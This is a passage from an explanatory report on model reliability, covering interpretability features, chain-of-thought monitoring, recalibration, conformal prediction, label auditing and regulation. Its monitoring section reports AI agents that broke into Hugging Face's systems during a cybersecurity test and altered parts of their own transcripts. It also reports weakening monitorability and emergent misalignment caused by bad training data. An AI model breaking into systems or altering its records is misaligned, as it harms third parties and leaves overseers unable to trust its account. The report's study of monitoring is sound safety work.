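5. Look at the passages in which each feature is most active, and give it a name.

The first part of the loss penalizes inaccurate rebuilding. The second part penalizes active features, so most stay at zero for any given word. Researchers hope that each remaining feature has a single meaning, unlike the units, which many features share.

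The penalty also influences which features appear. In the pump network, a worn bearing with a blocked intake gives the activity (0.5, 0.87). The autoencoder could rebuild this from a bearing feature and an intake feature, each with a value of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. It could also use one feature for the combination, for a penalty of λ. If the combination is common enough, training will favor the single feature, and an engineer who watches only the intake feature will miss those pumps. The list of features therefore depends on the penalty and the number of features allowed, as well as on the network under study.

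### Tracing a false answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to replace parts of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku with more readable features. They then traced how those features affected one another.

One of their cases concerned made-up facts. When someone asked the model about a person, features linked to declining to answer were active by default. If the name was familiar, "known entity" features suppressed those default features and the model answered. So the model named Michael Jordan's sport but declined to name one for Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers switched on the "known entity" features for Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

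The same mechanism seemed to explain an error that nobody had provoked. When someone asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. It recognised his name, which had apparently suppressed its tendency to decline even though it lacked the answer. In principle, a monitor could watch for cases where the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. But Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They examined their cases one at a time and did not measure how often this signal would predict a false answer in ordinary use.

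### Features that respond to bad training data

Training a language model on wrong answers in one narrow field, such as car repair or health, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the source of this effect. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activity before and after such training and picked out the features whose activity had risen most. They then increased or reduced each one to see whether the behaviour changed.

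One feature had an especially strong effect on behaviour. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it in a misaligned model improved that model's behaviour. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature because, in ordinary text, it was most active in passages that quote morally dubious characters.

The researchers also trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. In some cases, the feature was already more active when only 5% of the answers were wrong, while the behavioural test still found no misalignment. This is the clearest evidence that looking inside a model can reveal the effect of bad data before an ordinary test does. But the researchers had found the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned, much as Adebayo and colleagues could detect the tag once they knew to test for it. The result therefore doesn't show that someone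 watching thousands of features would have noticed the right one in advance.

### Negative results and work since

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoders with simple probes for recognising harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training examples. A simple probe on the model's raw activity did almost perfectly, while probes restricted to a few autoencoder features did worse on the new kinds of request. The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, though it had found them helpful for spotting flaws in datasets.

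These results are compatible with OpenAI's because the two teams started from different positions. The DeepMind team knew what it was looking for and had labels, so a probe should do well, while OpenAI's researchers began without a label for the cause. An autoencoder can help engineers find what to look for, and a simple probe may then be better for monitoring it.

Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes the DeepMind team as saying in December 2025 that most existing techniques have trouble with the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. Developers are nevertheless starting to use these techniques outside the laboratory. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), researchers from Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor training runs and find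 faults in them.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, which is much easier to read than their internal activity. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, describes a common arrangement in which one language model reviews another's actions and reasoning. If the agent that rewrites the utility's sensor software deletes a backup, the record of its actions looks the same whether it had confirmed that a newer copy existed or had misread its instructions. Its reasoning may show which happened.

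OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that saw only a model's actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read its reasoning. Longer reasoning made problems easier to detect. *Monitoring Monitorability* concludes that leading models are generally but not perfectly monitorable, and cautions that this may change with different training methods or larger models. An earlier paper by researchers from several companies and institutes, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), makes a similar point and recommends monitoring the reasoning to supplement other safety methods.

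An incident in July 2026 shows the value of written reasoning and some of its limits. Henry recounts that during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitor of written reasoning was not running at the time, but OpenAI estimated that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is OpenAI's own judgement in hindsight, although NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's strengthened system flagged suspicious behaviour in a simulation of the incident.

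Outside investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another. They could not run the main model themselves, and Henry found no mention of the model's internal activity in METR's 91-page report. METR found that agents had altered small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigation therefore depended largely on the agents' own account of their actions.

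Even an unaltered account can leave out something that affected the answer. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the visible reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra was a less dependable guide to the model's behaviour than its predecessor's had been, and that some test runs contained actions but no written reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as the earlier model. Astra may have behaved better, but the drop is harder to interpret because the monitor may also have had less information.

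The problem seems to extend beyond one model. Drawing on AISI's tests of unreleased models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

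OpenAI is looking into monitoring a model's internal activity as one alternative. The probes used for this need labelled examples, however. If the labels come from people or programs that read the model's written reasoning, they will be wrong most often where that reasoning leaves something out. The probe would then learn to score those cases as harmless, just as the pump model learned low scores from failures that the crews never recorded.

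## Which remedies work, and where do they stop?

Someone who suspects a model's scores are wrong can correct the scores, clean the training records, check a sample of the answers, or limit what the model may decide. Most of these remedies need reliable outcome labels, and the easiest work only while new cases resemble old ones.

### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration learns a correction from labelled cases that played no part in training, then applies it to every new score. The model's own parameters stay as they are. Three methods are common:

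- Platt scaling takes the raw score z of a yes-or-no model and computes 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)). A program chooses the two numbers a and b that give the lowest loss on the held-out cases. Changing b moves all the log-odds up or down together, as the prior-shift correction does, while a changes how widely they spread.
- Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down. It starts from the observed frequency at each score and merges neighbours that are in the wrong order. Suppose equal numbers of pumps have scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and 60%, 50% and 70% of them fail. The method merges the first two groups and gives both a score of 0.55. It can follow errors of almost any shape, but it needs more data than Platt scaling.
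- Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax step. It works for any number of possible answers. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence and one below 1 raises it, but the top answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

For example, suppose that for each of 100 held-out pumps, a model gives its chosen answer a logit of 2.77 and the other answer a logit of 0. The exponentials are 16 and 1, so the model is 94% confident, but only 80 of the answers are right. The program tries different temperatures and compares the average loss:

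| Temperature | Top logit after division | Confidence | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 2.77 | 94% | 0.615 |
| 1.5 | 1.85 | 86% | 0.516 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 80% | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 72% | 0.519 |

The loss is lowest at a temperature of 2, where the confidence equals the share of correct answers. In practice, the same temperature is applied to cases with many different logits, so the match is usually only approximate.

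Recalibration often brings a model's confidence very close to its accuracy. Guo and colleagues recalibrated a 110-layer network that sorts photographs into 100 classes. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 16.5% to 5.0% with isotonic regression and to 1.3% with temperature scaling. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method, raised the ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted about 10,000 parameters to only 5,000 photographs.

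None of the three main methods can separate cases that have the same score. If indoor and outdoor pumps both score 0.30 but fail at different rates, the utility needs something like multicalibration.

### Image models since 2017

Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks were more overconfident, which suggested that calibration would keep getting worse as accuracy improved. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image models and found no such general trend. The best recent designs, including vision transformers, were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on familiar photographs but better calibrated on distorted ones. The amount of training data didn't explain the differences between families. Versions of one model pretrained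 on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images had almost identical ECEs after temperature scaling (0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185).

Some later models are underconfident rather than overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this in three newer designs when they were tested on familiar photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the transformer, which left ConvNeXt slightly better calibrated.

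Engineers can therefore no longer predict from an image model's age whether it will be overconfident or underconfident. Results on everyday photographs also may not carry over to other kinds of images. On four medical datasets, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

### Recalibrated scores under shift

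Guo and colleagues assumed that the cases used for recalibration come from the same source as the cases the model will later be used on. Suppose the utility installs its model, with a temperature of 2, in a region where only 60% of these answers are right. If the logits haven't changed, the model still reports 80%. The right temperature would be about 6.8, but the engineers need labels from the new region to work that out.

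Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how far such scores drift when the data change. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five strengths each. They also took data about clicks on online advertisements and replaced some of the recorded categories with random ones. They tested temperature scaling and ensembles of ten networks with different random starting points. An ensemble averages its members' probabilities, so disagreement lowers its confidence. If two networks are each 95% confident in different answers, their average gives neither answer more than 50%.

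| ECE on shifted data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| Advertisement clicks, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

Temperature scaling still helped with most of the distorted photographs, but it made the click model worse. The ensemble was best on photographs. On the clicks, it had a better Brier score but no advantage in ECE. Ensembles take several times as much compute to train and run, but five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles.

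Recalibration can also make the newer, underconfident models less well calibrated when the data shift. Suppose a model is 80% confident and right 90% of the time, so engineers raise its confidence to 90%. If a shift then lowers its accuracy to 80%, the original scores would have been correct. Something like this seems to have happened to EVA, another newer design that Hekler and colleagues tested. Temperature scaling increased its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two strongest levels of distortion.

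Artificial distortions only roughly imitate real changes in data. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks with real shifts, such as a new scanner or a different population. Calibration was best with ensembles of networks first trained on very large image collections, with each network recalibrated before their predictions were averaged. For a single network, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the recalibration data, about one for every ten familiar images, improved calibration under shift. It often worsened calibration on familiar images, probably because it lowered confidence everywhere. With ensembles, adding textures often made calibration under shift worse.

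Even these methods can fall short on satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 pretrained networks on clear images and on images with simulated cloud and other faults. On two of the datasets, average ECE rose from 0.023 in clear conditions to 0.44 under cloud for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.024 to 0.25 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could offset the decline in calibration. A third method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

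Researchers are still proposing new training methods for this problem. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a lower ECE than most competing methods at every level of distortion, but its image tests again used artificial distortions.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. For example, if a model identifies the fault behind each pump alarm, a utility can require the set to include the true fault at least 90% of the time.

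1. Take 99 past alarms with known faults that played no part in training.
2. For each alarm, subtract the probability that the model gave the true fault from 1. A high result means the model did badly.
3. Sort the results and take the 90th smallest, say 0.85.
4. For each new alarm, list every fault with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

If the model gives a worn bearing 0.70, a blocked intake 0.20 and a faulty sensor 0.10, the set contains the first two. With n past cases and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest result, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, and

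P(true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes only that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely. The new alarm's result is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model is poorly calibrated or inaccurate, but a poor model's sets are long and may often list every fault.

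The guarantee is an average over all new cases. Suppose 90% of the pumps stand indoors, where the sets contain the true fault 94% of the time, and 10% stand outdoors, where they contain it only 54% of the time. The overall coverage is

0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.90

so the method has kept its promise while failing nearly half the outdoor pumps. The engineers can calculate a separate threshold for outdoor pumps, but only if the records show which pumps those are. They would need at least 9 past outdoor cases to guarantee 90% coverage and at least 99 to guarantee 99%. The guarantee also averages over the possible choices of past cases. With one particular set of 99, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three points.

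A distribution shift breaks the assumption of exchangeability. Engineers can adjust the method for a prior shift if they know the new frequencies, but not for a change that nobody has noticed. A very strange input may still produce a short set, because the sets depend on the model's own probabilities. The small vibration model was almost certain of failure at a reading of 35, so its set would probably contain only that answer. Wrong labels also cause trouble, because the guarantee covers the recorded fault, whether or not it was the real one.

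### Auditing the training records

Engineers can also look for bad labels before training. One widely used method, confident learning, uses a model's confidence to find them:

1. Divide the records into five parts. Train a model on four parts and score the fifth, and repeat until every record has a score from a model that never trained on it.
2. For each possible label, calculate the average probability the models give it among the records that carry it.
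3. Flag a record if the probability of some other label is above that label's average.

The method found many of the ImageNet errors described earlier, but it does not reliably distinguish a wrong label from a correct label on a rare case. If a pump from a small manufacturer fails at low vibration, a model trained on few such pumps may give the correct label a low probability, and the method can't distinguish that label from a clerical error.

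*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem on artificial data in which one class makes up 10% of the examples. The researchers mislabeled five examples in each class, but the ten examples that a detector ranked most suspicious all came from the small class. After they recalibrated the underlying model, the detector flagged examples from both classes.

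Chibane and colleagues tested several detectors on 19 tables and text collections whose labels came from simple rules. Between 3% and 50% of the labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. The researchers deleted the suspicious records, trained a new model on the rest and measured its loss on clean test data. They reported that recalibration significantly improved the results. The main tests used correct labels for the recalibration, which a company with messy records may not have. However, the researchers also reported gains when those labels were noisy or scarce.

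Recalibration reduces the risk of deleting rare cases but doesn't remove it. Suppose a utility has 10,000 records, including 200 with wrong labels and 100 correct records of a rare fault. A detector flags 300 records, of which 150 have wrong labels, 80 are correct records of the rare fault and 70 are other correct records. If the engineers delete all 300, the next model has only 20 examples of the fault. If they clean the test set in the same way, they also remove most of the evidence of the damage. It is safer to have someone check the 300 records and correct the 150 wrong labels.

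An audit of this kind may also miss failures that crews never recorded, because the model has learned to predict "no failure" for many failing pumps. To find these failures, the utility could compare the records for a random sample of pumps with an independent source, such as repair invoices. Counting records by manufacturer, age and location would show which kinds of pump are missing.

### Routine labelled samples

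None of these methods shows whether the model is still right after a change that nobody expected. The most dependable check is to take a random sample of recent cases at regular intervals and find out the true answers. If the model's accuracy is p and the sample has n cases, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model is 90% accurate, estimating its accuracy from 100 labels gives a standard error of 3 percentage points, and using 400 labels gives 1.5. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

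Suppose the utility raises an alarm when the measured accuracy is at least two standard errors below 90%.

| Labels per month | Alarm at or below | Chance of an alarm if true accuracy is still 90% | If it has dropped to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | about 4% | about 43% |
| 400 | 87% | about 3% | about 88% |

The utility would probably miss a five-point drop in the first month with 100 labels, but would probably catch it with 400. If a radiologist needs five minutes to reread an X-ray, 400 labels take about 33 hours.

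Checking calibration takes more labels than checking accuracy. To measure how often answers with 90% confidence are right, with a standard error of 3 percentage points, a hospital needs 100 labels from that group alone. It can sample more heavily from the scores that matter most if it corrects for this when calculating the overall figure. The sample has to include cases the model was sure about, and labelers should not see the model's answer first.

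Late labels and overhauled pumps remain a problem, and label-free monitors can fill only some of the gap.

### Local validation, abstention and the off switch

A hospital can avoid some failures by testing a model on its own patients before anyone acts on the scores. A local test would show, for example, that the second Epic Sepsis Model needs a different alert threshold there than at another hospital. But the test has to include enough sepsis cases. If one patient in 100 develops sepsis, records from 5,000 patients contain only about 50 cases. If the model catches 30 of them, its measured detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 74%.

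Once the model is in use, it can abstain when its confidence is low and leave those cases to doctors. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time overall, but only half the time on the 10% of cases where it is least confident. If doctors take over those cases, the model's accuracy on the rest is 94%. How well abstention works depends mainly on whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Minderer and colleagues compared two versions of an image model, one with an error rate 8 points lower and the other with an expected calibration error (ECE) 0.009 lower. The more accurate version had a lower total penalty for errors and abstentions unless the model abstained on more than about 70% of images.

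Abstention rules, which withhold a model's low-confidence answers, can miss mistakes made with high confidence. Lehmann and colleagues found that average accuracy fell to 15% under the heaviest simulated cloud, yet the models were so confident that an abstention rule would have withheld almost none of their answers. A separate check on the input, such as a measurement of cloud cover, could stop those images before the model scores them.

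The last resort is to stop using the model. That decision is easier if the utility agrees on a rule beforehand, for example that it will switch the model off if accuracy is at or below 87% in two consecutive monthly samples of 400. If true accuracy is still 90%, the chance of this happening is about one in 1,000. If true accuracy has dropped to 85%, the chance is about 77%. The utility also needs an alternative. If it has dismissed the engineers who used to plan the overhauls, it may have to keep running a model it no longer trusts.

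### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires several of these remedies for "high-risk" systems. High-risk uses include credit scoring and safety components in the water supply, so the utility would have to work out whether its pump model counts as a safety component.

- Article 10 covers data. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also take account of the setting in which people will use the system.
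- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life. The provider must state the accuracy, and how it measured it, in the instructions for use. The article sets no figure and doesn't mention calibration.
- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

Under Articles 14 and 26, the people who oversee the system must be able to stop it, and an organisation that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider.

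These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect in July 2026. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

It is also unclear what counts as adequate monitoring. In *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, Gauci (2026) notes that NIST's report on monitoring found no validated methods or agreed metrics, and argues that Europe needs more technical standards and clearer guidance.

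In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical AI products as devices. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but a slow loss of accuracy may never lead to such a report. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA encourages manufacturers to plan how they will monitor a model's performance after release and to describe the plan in their applications for authorisation. Such guidance is not legally binding, although the FDA can require monitoring for particular devices. Under separate guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer can get advance approval for specified changes, such as retraining on new data, if it also sets out how it will test them. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how best to measure the performance of medical AI in everyday use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger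 a response.
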